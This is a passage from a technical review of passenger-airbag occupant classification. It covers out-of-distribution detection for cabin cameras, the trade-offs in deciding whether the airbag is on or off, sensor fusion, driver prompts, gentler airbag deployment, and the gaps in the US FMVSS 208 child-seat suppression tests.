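*HOOD* (Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach, 2023) applied this idea to a 60 GHz radar that detects people indoors. The researchers trained its autoencoders on people who were sitting, standing or lying still, some of them near moving objects. If a scene contained only objects, the redrawing error was usually high and the system reported that nobody was there. The average AUROC was 94.36 percent. The system has the advantage of only having to separate people from everything else, and it combines 10 seconds of radar data to pick up faint movements. The researchers did not test it in a car.

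In camera images, even parts of the picture that don't matter contribute to the error. New upholstery can raise it even if the classifier recognizes the passenger correctly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the same problem with a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling makes its network uncertain, although the color has nothing to do with collisions.

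Designers can also add a class for "anything else" and train it on examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network recognized bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Similarly, an occupant classifier whose extra class was trained on bags and boxes might recognize a suitcase as "anything else" but not a dog.

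### An autoencoder that redraws its own drawings

Dias Da Cruz, Taetz and colleagues (2022), in *Autoencoder Attractors for Uncertainty Estimation*, developed a detector specifically with car cabins in mind. It feeds the autoencoder's output back in as the next input:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ)

where *f* encodes and redraws an image. An image that *f* leaves unchanged is a fixed point. It is also an attractor if repeated redrawing pulls nearby images toward it. With ordinary numbers, *f*(*x*) = 5 + *x*/2 has an attractor at 10, so a start at 14 leads to 12, 11, 10.5 and so on.

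The researchers wanted the training images to become attractors, so they ran through the training set 25,000 times. An image of a new adult should then move toward a similar adult from the training set. An unfamiliar image may lie between several attractors, and a slight change to the network can send it to a different one. Dropout supplies these slight changes. For each new image, the system works as follows:

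1. It draws a random dropout mask, which switches off about a third of the units, and keeps that mask for the whole round.
2. It encodes the image as 64 numbers and redraws it.
3. It sends the redrawn image through the same masked network again.
4. A small classifier computes the class probabilities from the 64 numbers of this second pass.
5. The system repeats the round with new masks, 20 times in all, and averages the probabilities.
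6. If the entropy of the average is at or below a chosen limit, it accepts the most likely class. Otherwise it rejects the input.

The network might classify a child seat as an adult under some masks and as an empty bench under others. The average prediction then has high entropy, and the system rejects the image. But if the network classifies the seat as an adult under all 20 masks, the entropy is low and the system accepts the wrong class.

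Dias Da Cruz and colleagues tested the effect of the repetition by comparing two passes with one. They did not check whether the training images had become attractors, because that required too much computation.

### A test with child seats, dogs and washing machines

For the test, the team created SVIRO-Uncertainty, a set of computer-generated images of the rear bench of a Volkswagen Sharan. In the training scenes, each of the three seats is either empty or occupied by an adult, which gives eight classes for the whole bench. The test scenes add new adults, child and infant seats, and objects such as dogs, plants, musical instruments, televisions and washing machines. The network should classify everything except an adult as an empty seat. This would give the correct status for an airbag that is OFF for both empty seats and child restraints.

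The table gives the AUROC first and the FPR95 second, both in percent. The dropout column shows results for ordinary classifiers run 20 times with dropout, and the ensemble column shows results for ensembles of ten ordinary classifiers.

| Test images | Number | Attractor autoencoder | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 photographs | 2,500 | 95.4 / 26.9 | 74.6 / 60.4 | 77.7 / 57.1 |
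| New adults | 2,617 | 87.8 / 62.9 | 95.2 / 8.9 | 91.1 / 28.8 |
| Child and infant seats | 490 | 54.0 / 88.8 | 17.5 / 95.7 | 28.1 / 98.0 |
| Objects | 1,622 | 68.9 / 84.1 | 64.7 / 85.3 | 57.4 / 86.5 |
| Adults and seats | 896 | 58.8 / 93.2 | 36.3 / 97.4 | 39.5 / 96.9 |
| Adults and objects | 1,421 | 78.8 / 76.1 | 70.1 / 77.4 | 71.1 / 77.8 |
| Adults, seats and objects | 1,676 | 62.2 / 88.7 | 42.1 / 96.4 | 45.8 / 95.5 |

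In the first row, the detector had to distinguish cabin images from CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. In the other rows, it had to distinguish scenes that the network had classified correctly from scenes it had classified wrongly. The fall from 95.4 to 62.2 percent therefore reflects both a harder set of images and a different task. The second task is closer to what a car needs, because an unfamiliar image does no harm if the network classifies it correctly.

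On the mixed test, the attractor autoencoder gave the correctly classified scene lower entropy than the misclassified one in 62.2 percent of pairs. The other two methods were below 50 percent, so their networks tended to be more certain when they were wrong. A threshold that accepts 95 percent of the attractor autoencoder's correct classifications also accepts 88.7 percent of its wrong ones, so it catches about one error in nine.

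Child and infant seats gave the worst results. On these scenes, a third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, was 0.4 percent for the dropout network and 8.9 percent for the attractor autoencoder. This area cannot fall below roughly half the share of scenes that a network classified correctly, so the dropout network was right on at most about one in 100 scenes and the attractor autoencoder on at most about one in six.

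Each seat can only be labeled "adult" or "empty", and the right answer in this row is an empty bench, so every wrong answer includes at least one adult who isn't there. On a front seat, the "adult" label would turn the airbag on in front of a child restraint. The attractor autoencoder accepted 88.8 percent of these errors.

Using repeated passes instead of a single pass raised the AUROC from 73.4 to 95.4 percent on the CIFAR10 photographs and from 48.4 to 62.2 percent on the mixed test.

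Adding examples of child seats to the training data apparently improved the detection of errors more than any of the detectors did. In the thesis, Dias Da Cruz also trained on scenes with adults, child seats and infant seats, each with its own class. The AUROC of dropout then rose from 17.5 to 89.7 percent on new seats and from 42.1 to 75.3 percent on the mixed test. On the mixed test, the ensemble reached 77.8 percent, and a version of the autoencoder that learns to redraw each scene as a different scene of the same class reached 77.1 percent with a single pass. The comparison with the earlier networks isn't exact, because these networks trained on unaltered images and had more classes to choose from. Objects were still missing from the training data, and all three methods scored between 73 and 76 percent on them.

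No supplier would leave child seats out of the training data, so the first experiment exaggerates the danger from ordinary child seats. But it fairly represents what may happen with a kind of occupant or object that nobody thought to include.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Nobody knows how often they occur in real cars, but suppose it is one trip in 1,000. A detector catches 95 percent of these trips and wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary ones, which is far better than the results on the mixed test. Of 100,000 trips, 100 are unfamiliar and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary trips. The share of alarms that are right is

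95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9 percent.

A driver who makes two trips a day would get a false alarm about every ten days and a correct one less than once a year. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag at most about one ordinary trip in 1,000 while still catching 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

If the classifier would have labeled 80 percent of the unfamiliar trips correctly anyway, only 19 of the 5,090 alarms would coincide with an error. Hodge and colleagues criticize research that treats "unfamiliar" as "unsafe", noting that a system can handle a new situation safely.

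Tests usually measure errors per image, but drivers experience them over a whole trip. A detector that checks one image a second and wrongly flags 5 percent of them would produce about 60 false flags in 20 minutes. Averaging over time can remove many of these, but it also delays correct alarms. Engineers therefore need to measure false alarms per trip, after any averaging.

A detector can be useful even if few of its alarms are correct, since checking on an infant may justify many needless checks. But a low share of correct alarms limits how drastic the response to an alarm can be.

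### Inputs close to the known classes

Researchers call an unfamiliar input "far" if it looks very different from the training data and "near" if it resembles a known class. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that OpenOOD, a common test collection, makes this distinction. For a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR10, OpenOOD's far images include handwritten digits and house numbers, while its near images show other everyday objects and animals.

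CIFAR10 photographs are far from any cabin image, and a cabin camera will never produce one. The unfamiliar inputs that matter in a car are mostly near ones, such as a child seat with an unusual shell or a large dog sitting upright. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) makes the same point about safety-critical systems in general and criticizes testing mostly on far images. According to *BootOOD* (2025), many methods that do well on far inputs struggle with near ones.

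Larger networks have made unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) used three sizes of DINOv3, a general image network from Meta. The larger the network, the better its features separated CIFAR10 images from the similar ones in CIFAR100.

But detection is still far from reliable. The benchmark *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested eight networks, each with 21 detectors, on unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set. The best combination, a DINOv3 model with 6.7 billion parameters and a refined version of the Mahalanobis distance, had an FPR95 of 64.4 percent, even though the model classifies 90.1 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. An older ResNet-50 with its best detector had an FPR95 of 80.2 percent. These results suggest that much better classifiers are only somewhat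 better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Vision-language models can also detect unfamiliar inputs, because they can compare an image with words. Hodge and colleagues describe work by Fort and others in which such a model was given the names of the unfamiliar classes and detected unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones with over 90 percent accuracy. A carmaker could supply words such as "dog", "cello" and "washing machine", but *Fi-ImageNet-1k* found that the size and choice of the vocabulary were crucial. A list would also be little help with a new model of child seat, because it has the same name as the old ones.

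*ClusterMine* (2025) collects suitable words from large bodies of text instead of using a fixed list of known classes. Its AUROC was 86.0 percent on one near test and 95.9 percent on a second, compared with 79.7 and 92.5 percent for MCM, an older method. The choice of test can reverse the ranking. MCM came first of six methods on a set of photographs of places but last on the second near test. About 60 percent of the place photographs overlap with the known classes, so a detector can score well there by rejecting images it should accept. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) likewise argues that rankings of such detectors do not transfer.

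A general model's training data may also include too few images like those from a cabin camera. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested three detectors based on CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, on a task from its collection of 3.1 million specialized images. The CLIP-based detectors generally did worse than detectors built for the task, and CLIP was also worse at classifying the images. Infrared images of car seats are specialized too, so a carmaker can't assume that a model trained on web photographs will detect what is unusual in them.

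### What fits in a car

Like the classifier, a detector runs before any crash and can take a few seconds. Memory and processing speed limit it more, because it runs on a cheap chip that may also run other tasks.

The highest softmax probability needs only a comparison. With 512 features and four classes, the Mahalanobis distance takes only about a million multiplications, less than a thousandth of what a small image network such as ResNet-18 needs for one picture. An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the memory and computing of one. The attractor autoencoder stores a single network, but with 20 masks and two passes each, it has to encode 40 images and redraw at least 20 for one decision. That may be manageable at 64 by 64 pixels, though Dias Da Cruz and colleagues do not report how long it takes.

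The model that did best on *Fi-ImageNet-1k* is far too large for such a chip. Its 6.7 billion parameters take up 6.7 gigabytes even at one byte each. Kahya and colleagues' radar system runs on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a hobby computer from 2018 with one gigabyte of memory.

Running a large model on a server would avoid the memory limit, but it would depend on the car's connection and require sending pictures of the people inside. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025) recommends processing such images in the car to protect privacy.

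For a safety function, engineers need to know a detector's worst-case execution time, the longest its calculation can take on a given chip, as well as its average speed. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers on these detectors report running times, and even fewer consider the worst case. If a detector usually finishes in half a second but occasionally takes ten seconds, the airbag status may be out of date when the car drives off.

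## What the car should do when the classification is doubtful

When the system rejects a classification, the car still has to store an airbag status, because a crash may happen before the doubt is resolved. Designers therefore have to decide in advance whether to risk leaving an adult without an airbag (OFF) or deploying one in front of an infant (ON).

### When ON is worth the risk

Let *p* be the probability that the passenger is a child, *B* the average benefit of ON to an adult, and *C* the average harm of ON to a child. Compared with OFF, the expected gain from ON is

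(1 − *p*) *B* − *p* *C*

which is positive only if

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose, for illustration, that in 1,000 crashes hard enough to fire the airbag, it would save five lives if every passenger were an adult and take 50 if every passenger were an infant. *C* is then ten times *B*, and the limit is 1/11, or about 9 percent. If *C* were 30 times *B*, the limit would be about 3 percent. *C* is larger because the bag can kill an infant in almost any crash that fires it, while an adult needs it only in a severe one, not because a child's life counts for more than an adult's.

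This rule can lead to a different decision than acting on the most likely class. Suppose a classifier gives 80 percent to adult, 12 to child restraint, 6 to child and 2 to empty. Adult is the most likely class, but if the designers exclude the empty seat, where the airbag can't hurt anyone, the two child classes have a combined probability of 18/98, or about 18 percent, and the airbag should be OFF.

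The limit also depends on the seat belt. *B* is about three times as large for an unbelted adult as for a belted one, by the NHTSA estimates given earlier. That would raise the limit from 9 percent to 24 percent if *C* stayed the same, but *C* also changes, because braking throws an unbelted child toward the dashboard. Greenwell (2013) notes in the NHTSA report *Evaluation of the Certified-Advanced Air Bags* that manufacturers may treat belted and unbelted passengers differently if the passengers' size is between that of a six-year-old and a small woman.

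A classifier's percentages reflect how common children were in its training examples. Suppose half the examples showed children, and the classifier gives a passenger a 20 percent chance of being a child, or odds of 1 to 4. If only one front passenger in 20 is really a child, the odds before any measurement are 1 to 19, not the 1 to 1 of the training examples. The corrected odds are 1/4 × 1/19 = 1/76, or a probability of 1.3 percent. The car would turn the airbag off at 20 percent but leaves it on at 1.3 percent.

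### When the probability itself is wrong

The rule works only if *p* is accurate. Among passengers to whom the classifier gives a 3 percent chance of being a child, about three in 100 should be children. Engineers can check this for inputs that resemble the training examples, but the results are little evidence of accuracy on other inputs. If a blanket covers an infant carrier and the classifier returns "adult" at 97 percent, the airbag turns on because 3 percent is below the 9 percent limit. A stricter limit would help little, since the classifier might just as well have returned 99.9 percent, and would also switch the airbag off for many ordinary adults.

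An out-of-distribution detector can correct the probability. If *u* is the chance that the input really is unfamiliar, and *q* is the share of children among unfamiliar inputs, then

*p*′ = (1 − *u*) *p* + *u* *q*

With *p* at 3 percent and *q* at 50 percent, *p*′ exceeds the 9 percent limit only if *u* is above 13 percent. In the earlier example of a good detector and one unfamiliar trip in 1,000, only 1.9 percent of alarms were correct, so an alarm would raise the probability of a child from 3 to 3.9 percent. The airbag should therefore stay ON. If *C* were 30 times *B*, the same alarm would justify turning it OFF.

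The right response to an alarm therefore depends on *u* and *q*, which nobody has measured in traffic, and on how much worse one error is than the other. NHTSA faced a similar uncertainty when it wrote the airbag rule. It gave priority to reducing the danger from the bag, as long as manufacturers also improved on the protection that airbags already provided.

### Defaulting to OFF or to ON

Some carmakers require evidence of an adult before the system enables the airbag. According to Kia's *Main components of the Occupant Detection System (ODS)*, the OFF lamp lights unless the system detects a properly seated adult, meaning someone who is upright, centered and belted, with legs extended and feet on the floor. This default protects a child whom the system can't place in any class. It doesn't help if the system classifies a covered carrier as an adult with high confidence.

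Under this default, adults who sit badly can lose the front airbag and, in some cars, other protection too. According to Mazda's *How to Use the Front Passenger Occupant Classification System*, OFF also disables the passenger's side and knee airbags and the belt pretensioner, which tightens the belt at the start of a crash.

Pickup trucks with manual switches for the passenger airbag provide a rough estimate of how many adults die because the airbag is off. Manufacturers fitted the switches because many of these trucks had no back seat. Morgan (2003), in *Results of the Survey on the Use of Passenger Air Bag On-Off Switches*, found the airbag off for 17 percent of adult passengers. Airbags reduce adult deaths in all crashes by about 12 percent, so the switches lowered the benefit to about 10 percent. Crashes up to the end of 2001 killed 729 adult passengers in such trucks, and Morgan estimated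 that 17 of them would have lived if the airbag had always been on for adults. By the same arithmetic, an automatic system that wrongly turned the airbag off for 5 percent of adults would have led to about five more deaths than one that always left it on for them.

Carmakers choose different defaults after a fault. According to Kia's *Conditions and operation of the front passenger Occupant Detection System (ODS)*, a malfunction leaves the passenger airbag ON, with the OFF lamp dark and the general airbag warning lamp lit. In the Mazda, a possible malfunction turns the airbag OFF. Both choices can make sense under the rule. A failed sensor provides no information, so *p* is the share of children among front passengers. If that share is 5 percent, a designer who sets the limit at 9 percent should choose ON, and one who sets it at 3 percent should choose OFF.

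With an unfamiliar input, unlike a dead sensor, the system has detected something that doesn't look like an ordinary passenger. An adult is therefore less likely than usual, so turning the airbag off is easier to justify.

### Keeping the last class or waiting for a better one

A car could also keep the last reliable classification. If an adult leans over to pick something up and the camera image becomes unfamiliar, the passenger is still an adult, and switching the airbag off would be a mistake. The method also works well when a parent covers an infant carrier with a blanket, if the camera had a clear view of the carrier first.

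Keeping the last trusted class fails if the passenger changes. Suppose an adult rode in the seat yesterday, and today a parent straps in a carrier with its blanket already on. The last trusted class is "adult", which is wrong. Designers can delete the stored class when somebody opens the door, unbuckles the belt or takes their weight off the seat. But the child in Singh and colleagues' report climbed over from the back without opening a door, and a sibling's weight stayed on the seat.

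Waiting resolves the doubt if its cause is brief, such as a passenger settling in. The passenger airbag must still be either on or off in the meantime, and keeping it off for ten seconds at the start of a trip adds little risk. That is less than 1 percent of a 20-minute drive, and the car is often still parked or moving slowly.

Near a threshold, the status can keep changing. Honda's *Airbag System Indicators* warns that the OFF lamp may come on and go off periodically when the weight on the seat is close to the cutoff. Engineers often prevent this with two thresholds. For example, the airbag might turn on only above 32 kg and off only below 28 kg. Between the two, it keeps its previous status, so the airbag could be either on or off for a passenger who puts 30 kg on the seat. A system can also require ten seconds of consistent readings before it turns the airbag on but only one second before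 it turns it off. This makes it less likely to turn the airbag on wrongly, which is the more dangerous error.

None of this helps with a carrier that stays covered for the whole trip.

### Consulting a second sensor

A second sensor can resolve the doubt if it measures something different. When two sensors' readings are independent for a given kind of passenger, software can multiply their evidence:

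odds of a child = prior odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂

Each *L* is the ratio of how often a reading occurs with a child to how often it occurs with an adult. Suppose the prior odds of a child are 1 to 19, and a weight sensor reads 45 kg because the parent pulled the belt tight over an infant carrier. If that reading is twice as common with adults, *L*₁ is 1/2 and the odds fall to 1 to 38, or 2.6 percent, so the airbag is ON. An electrical sensor then registers almost no contact with a body. If that reading is 50 times as common with children, *L*₂ is 50 and the odds rise to 25 to 19, or 57 percent, so the airbag turns OFF.

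If a bladder in the cushion replaces the electrical sensor, the tight belt squeezes the bladder too, so it also reads 45 kg. If the software multiplies by another 1/2, the probability of a child falls to 1.3 percent. The bladder has only repeated the weight sensor's error, but the calculation counts its reading as new evidence and gives the wrong answer a higher probability.

The same problem limits how far redundancy can reduce errors. If two sensors each miss 2 percent of child restraints, and the misses are unrelated, both miss the same restraint in only 0.04 percent of cases. If half of each sensor's misses instead come from a condition that affects both, such as a blanket in front of two cameras, both miss in about 1 percent of cases. That is 25 times as often, and only half the error rate of a single sensor.

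Even sensors that work on different principles can share a weakness through their software. For example, the neural networks that interpret the radar and camera data might both have learned from recordings of the same few child seats.

Carmakers have long combined seat and belt measurements. Nissan's manual for the 2010 Xterra, for example, describes a system that uses a pressure sensor in the seat cushion together with seat belt sensors. A tight belt suggests a child restraint, but in 2000 Ford reported that a belt tension sensor it was evaluating had difficulty distinguishing a child seat installed with 134 newtons of belt force from a large adult straining against the belt. NHTSA replied that manufacturers could improve the technology and that such a system would also use factors other than belt tension.

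Designers must also choose what the car does when two sensors disagree. If it turns the airbag off whenever either sensor indicates a child, it misses fewer children but turns the airbag off for more adults. If each sensor mistakes 3 percent of adults for children and their errors are unrelated, the car would turn the airbag off for almost 6 percent of adults.

### Asking the driver

The driver usually knows who is in the seat, so the car could display a question for the driver to answer. Morgan's survey is the best evidence on how well this works, although it covers a manual airbag switch in pickup trucks in 2000 and isn't nationally representative. Interviewers in four states talked to drivers in stopped trucks and checked the switch position in 3,182 trucks.

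Ninety-seven percent of drivers knew how they had set the switch. They correctly turned the airbag off in 86 percent of cases with infants, but 48 percent of the airbags were on when the only front passengers were children aged one to 12. That share rose with age, from about a quarter for children aged six or under to 70 percent for those aged 11 or 12.

Many of these drivers were wrong about who needed protection. They knew that airbags endanger "small" children but had little idea what age that meant. More than half turned the airbag off for passengers of 70 or older, apparently because they had heard of the danger to short, elderly drivers who sit close to the steering wheel. Others forgot to use the switch, or left the airbag off permanently so that they couldn't forget to turn it off for a child. Of the four drivers who left the airbag on for an infant, two had borrowed the truck and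 two thought they had turned it off.

Morgan suggested that future cars might ask at startup whether the airbag should be on. The survey's results suggest that "Is there a child in the front seat?" would be a better question, because drivers can easily answer it, while many of those surveyed did not know when the airbag should be on. The car could then apply the rule itself. But a question that appeared after every false alarm would soon annoy drivers, and a driver used to dismissing it might do so when a child is in the seat.

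### Whether drivers notice the status lamp

With a status lamp, the system still decides whether to suppress the airbag, and people have to catch its errors. US rules require cars that suppress the airbag automatically to have a lamp that shows when the airbag is off. A lamp that shows when the airbag is on is optional, according to *Consumer Info Requirements*, an NHTSA page for car buyers.

This makes the more dangerous error harder to notice. A lamp lights up if the system mistakes an adult for a child, but if it mistakes an infant carrier for an adult, the lamp stays dark, as it does on most trips. In 2001 NHTSA was concerned that people might not read the manual closely enough to learn what a dark lamp means, and it allowed carmakers to add an explanatory label to the sun visor.

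The complaints after Nissan's first recall show that some people notice a lit lamp. But no field study seems to have measured how often drivers notice the lamp and act on it in a car with automatic suppression. Henriksson, Hallén and colleagues (1997), in *Passenger AIR-BAG Status Indication Awareness Study*, showed six sets of displays to people, including parents and grandparents of small children, and asked them what the displays meant and which were clearest. That tests whether people understand a display when somebody points it out, which is easier than noticing it while driving.

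Morgan's survey suggests that a lamp would solve only part of the problem. The manual switches had a light that showed when the airbag was off, and nearly every driver knew the airbag's status, but many still had the switch in the wrong position.

A driver also has to know which status is correct, and some manuals make this difficult. Mercedes-Benz explains that with a forward-facing child seat, the OFF lamp may be lit or dark, depending on the seat and the size of the child. Kia writes in one edition of *Safety features of your vehicle* that the lamp may turn on or off for children between 12 months and 12 years, and calls this "a normal condition". The lamp therefore can't reveal a wrong classification for these children. Kia's advice not to seat children in front is a better safeguard.

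The instructions are clearer for adults. If the lamp stays lit, Kia's *Safety features of your vehicle* tells the driver to switch off the ignition, have the passenger sit properly and restart the car. If the lamp is still lit after that, the passenger should move to the back. This is a sound fallback if someone notices the lamp, the driver is willing to stop, and the car has a back seat.

### Firing the airbag more gently

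Low-risk deployment reduces the harm from a wrong classification instead of trying to prevent the error. It usually relies on a dual-stage inflator, which has two gas charges. The control unit ignites both in a severe crash but only the first in a moderate one, so that the bag fills with less force. Engineers can also make a bag gentler by adding vents, making it smaller or changing where it emerges. *Low Risk Deployment Passenger Airbag System* (2007) describes a design with two bags on the dashboard, which allowed its developers to use weaker inflators. The design met the US injury limits in their tests.

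To certify such an airbag in the United States, a manufacturer first has to find out which stages fire in a 26 km/h (16 mph) crash into a barrier. Technicians then fire those stages with an unbelted dummy of a three- or six-year-old against the dashboard, once with its chest touching and once with its head touching. The forces on the dummy's head, neck and chest have to stay within set limits.

The same airbag also has to protect an unbelted man of average size in crashes at 32 to 40 km/h (20 to 25 mph). This is harder on the passenger side than the driver's, because the bag is larger and may hit small children. Carmakers told NHTSA that a first stage gentle enough for a child would often be too weak for the man at 40 km/h, and perhaps at 29. They therefore needed to fire both stages for him, but only one in the 26 km/h test. That leaves a gap of 6 km/h, between 26 and 32, and a crash sensor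 can't measure severity exactly in the first few milliseconds.

DaimlerChrysler, Volkswagen and BMW doubted that sensors could reliably separate a six-year-old from a small adult, but Volkswagen and BMW were confident that sensors could separate a small adult from an average man. NHTSA therefore changed the 26 km/h test to use a dummy of a small woman on the passenger side. A car can now use classification to fire one stage for children and small adults, and both stages for larger people. In a later letter, NHTSA confirmed that manufacturers may use any technology that adjusts airbag pressure to the occupant's class.

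Low-risk deployment of this kind still depends on a classifier, but the critical boundary is now between small adults and much larger ones. If the system mistakes a six-year-old for a small woman in a moderate crash, the child still gets the gentle bag. The child would face the full force only if the system mistook them for a much larger adult. A severe crash could still fire both stages.

The decision rule shows what a gentle bag is worth when the class is uncertain. Suppose it gives an adult 70 percent of the full benefit and does a child 5 percent of the full harm. With the full benefit set to 1 and the full harm to 10, these are the expected gains compared with OFF:

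| Probability of a child | Gentle bag | Full bag | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.69 | +0.89 | Full bag |
| 5% | +0.64 | +0.45 | Gentle bag |
| 50% | +0.10 | −4.50 | Gentle bag |
| 80% | −0.26 | −7.80 | OFF |

The gentle bag is the best choice when the probability *p* is between about 3 and 58 percent. That range is wide enough that the car could choose well even with a poor estimate of *p*. For example, if *p* is really 50 percent and the system estimates 5 percent, the car still makes the right choice.

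These numbers are right only if the gentle bag does little harm to a child, which is plausible for a six-year-old but not for an infant in a rear-facing seat, whose head is always close to the bag. For a one-year-old, the test that determines which stages to fire is a crash at 64 km/h (40 mph), so a gentle first stage isn't enough. In 2001 NHTSA believed that every manufacturer was planning to suppress the airbag for infants. It also thought that combining suppression with low-risk deployment might reduce the danger the most. The rule lets manufacturers choose a method separately for one-, three- and six-year-olds.

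Greenwell reports that most manufacturers decided to suppress the airbag for children. As of 2013, none had certified a system that tracks the passenger's movement and suppresses the airbag when the passenger comes too close to it. NHTSA's special investigations of crashes between 2004 and 2011 found no child killed by contact with the passenger airbag in a car certified to the new rule. That is encouraging for both suppressing the airbag and firing it gently, but few children ride in front, and the report does not compare cars that use the two methods.

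If a gentle bag did 50 percent of the full harm to an infant instead of 5 percent, it would be better than OFF only when the probability of an infant was below 12 percent. The probability is higher than that for a covered object that could well be an infant carrier, so the airbag should stay OFF until the system has good evidence of an adult.

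## What official tests cover and what they leave out

Official tests check a car's airbag status in a limited set of published situations. In the United States, a manufacturer that relies on suppression must pass the tests in Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208 (FMVSS 208) to sell a car. In Europe, Euro NCAP awards points toward a safety rating, so a manufacturer that leaves out a feature only loses points.

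### The US suppression tests

American manufacturers certify their own cars. NHTSA publishes the procedure it will follow if it tests a car, and a failure can lead to a recall or a fine. According to NHTSA (2024), manufacturers may use other methods to check that a car complies.

In the suppression tests, which don't involve a crash, a technician puts a child dummy on the front passenger seat, switches on the ignition and checks whether the airbag is off. The dummies represent a 12-month-old (sections S19 and S20 of the standard), a three-year-old (S21 and S22) and a six-year-old (S23 and S24). The procedures also include a small adult woman, for whom the airbag must be on.

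The infant test procedure calls for testing rear-facing restraints, such as infant carriers, both uncovered and under a towel or blanket of up to 1 kg. A company that wants to sell a camera system in the United States therefore has a strong reason to collect images of covered carriers, so they should no longer be unfamiliar to its classifier.

The dummies representing older children also sit on the seat without a restraint. NHTSA's *Suppression (Presence) Tests with the 3-year-old Hybrid III Child Dummy* lists positions that include sitting against the backrest, sitting away from it, sitting upright on the edge of the seat, and standing on the seat facing forward. NHTSA's *Suppression (Presence) Tests with the 6-year-old Hybrid III Child Dummy* includes the same three sitting positions. Both lists refer to the proposal that preceded the 2000 rule and have example photographs from a 1999 Volkswagen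 Jetta and a 1999 Cadillac DeVille. Testing at the seat edge is sensible because the recalled Hyundai system could classify a small child sitting there as an adult.

There is no suppression test for an adult who leans on the dashboard, and by 2024 no manufacturer had tried to certify a system that tracks the passenger's movement, according to NHTSA. The tests also leave out dogs, boxes, two children on one seat, and a child on an adult's lap.

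### A list of restraints from 1999 and 2007

An appendix to the standard lists the child restraints NHTSA may use in its tests. Until recently it listed 19 models. The earliest manufacturing date was December 1999 for seven of them and September 2007 for the other 12. Many were no longer on sale, so laboratories and carmakers had to search for secondhand ones.

In August 2024 the agency replaced every child restraint on its list. The new list has 20 restraints: one car bed, six rear-facing infant seats, and 13 larger seats and boosters. It applied to 40 percent of each manufacturer's new cars from 1 September 2025 and has applied to nearly all since 1 September 2026. Manufacturers that sell fewer than 5,000 cars a year in the United States have until September 2027, as do companies that finish or alter vehicles built by others. A later amendment to the standard, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle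 Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026), concerns seat belt warnings.

A car built in August 2025 could therefore still comply by passing tests with child seats from 1999 and 2007. Most cars now on American roads were built before August 2025.

Boosters got heavier in the meantime. Their average weight, including seats that convert into boosters, rose from 5.8 kg in NHTSA's 2015 data to 6.8 kg in 2020. Some are much heavier. The Cybex Eternis, now on the list, weighs 12.3 kg, so a 22 kg child in it puts about 34 kg on the vehicle seat.

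For the new list, NHTSA picked popular models and some with unusual weights or dimensions. It included infant seats with handles and sunshields, which it believes can mislead camera-based sensors. It did not specify colors or fabrics because, in its view, they do not affect suppression tests. That is reasonable for a weight sensor but doubtful for a camera, since the fabric of a child seat made a large difference to the networks that Dias Da Cruz and colleagues trained on SVIRO. A camera system could conceivably pass with a gray seat and fail with the same model in a bold pattern.

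### Thirteen cars and the new restraints

The carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, objected to the heavier seats. It argued that a six-year-old in a heavy booster weighs nearly as much as a small adult, so systems would confuse the two more often. It also argued that small passengers over 13 are more exposed to injury in the front than children under six, most of whom ride in the back.

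NHTSA responded by testing 13 cars. Only four kept the airbag off with every restraint in every configuration. Eight of the 13 passed with at least two of the three heavy seats the Alliance had singled out.

Weight alone didn't determine the results. NHTSA also measured the load at which each car switched the airbag on, which ranged from 25 to 39 kg. One car with a threshold of 33 kg passed with two of the heavy seats but failed with the third, the Chicco MyFit, even though it was the lightest of the three. The cause seemed to be how the Chicco's base pressed on the car's bladder sensor.

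The four cars that passed switched the airbag on at 25 to 35 kg, well below the weight of a small woman, so they apparently did not pass by leaving the airbag off for small adults. This weakens the Alliance's argument but does not refute it, because an adult who reclines or sits near the door can produce a reading much lower than her weight.

These tests are the most direct evidence that a pass can imply little about restraints that are not on the list. The 13 cars had presumably all met the standard with the old restraints, but nine failed with at least one of the restraints NHTSA tried. The agency chose demanding seats and did not describe the cars as a random sample, so the results do not show how often parents would encounter the problem. But NHTSA has told manufacturers since 2000 that the list is a minimum and that their systems should work with every restraint on the market. If manufacturers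 did test more widely, they evidently did not test seats like these or did not fix every problem they found.

The new list will also become outdated. NHTSA proposed 18 new models in October 2020. By the time it published the final rule, less than four years later, it had replaced six of them and corrected or updated the names of six more. Car and child seat manufacturers asked for more regular updates, but the agency declined to commit to a schedule because it wants to be free to respond to the market and set its own priorities. That reason is less persuasive given that the agency let 16 years pass between the last two lists.

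### A looser belt than parents use

The procedure allows no more than 134 newtons of tension in the belt that holds a child restraint. Three of the new models, the Cybex Cloud Q, the Britax Poplar and the Britax Grow With You ClickTight, have a built-in device that tightens the belt. According to the Alliance, such devices can raise the tension to 80 to 106 newtons above the limit. NHTSA tried them and confirmed that following the seat manufacturer's instructions exceeds the limit.

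NHTSA kept the three seats on the list and did not remove the limit from the standard. Instead, it will tell laboratories to feed in extra belt webbing so that the device stops at a lower tension. The official test of these seats will therefore use a looser belt than a careful parent would.

Extra belt tension makes a large difference for sensors that measure weight. When the belt is anchored to the car's body, 134 newtons of tension on each side adds about 27 kg to the load on the seat, and an extra 80 to 106 newtons per side adds another 16 to 22 kg.

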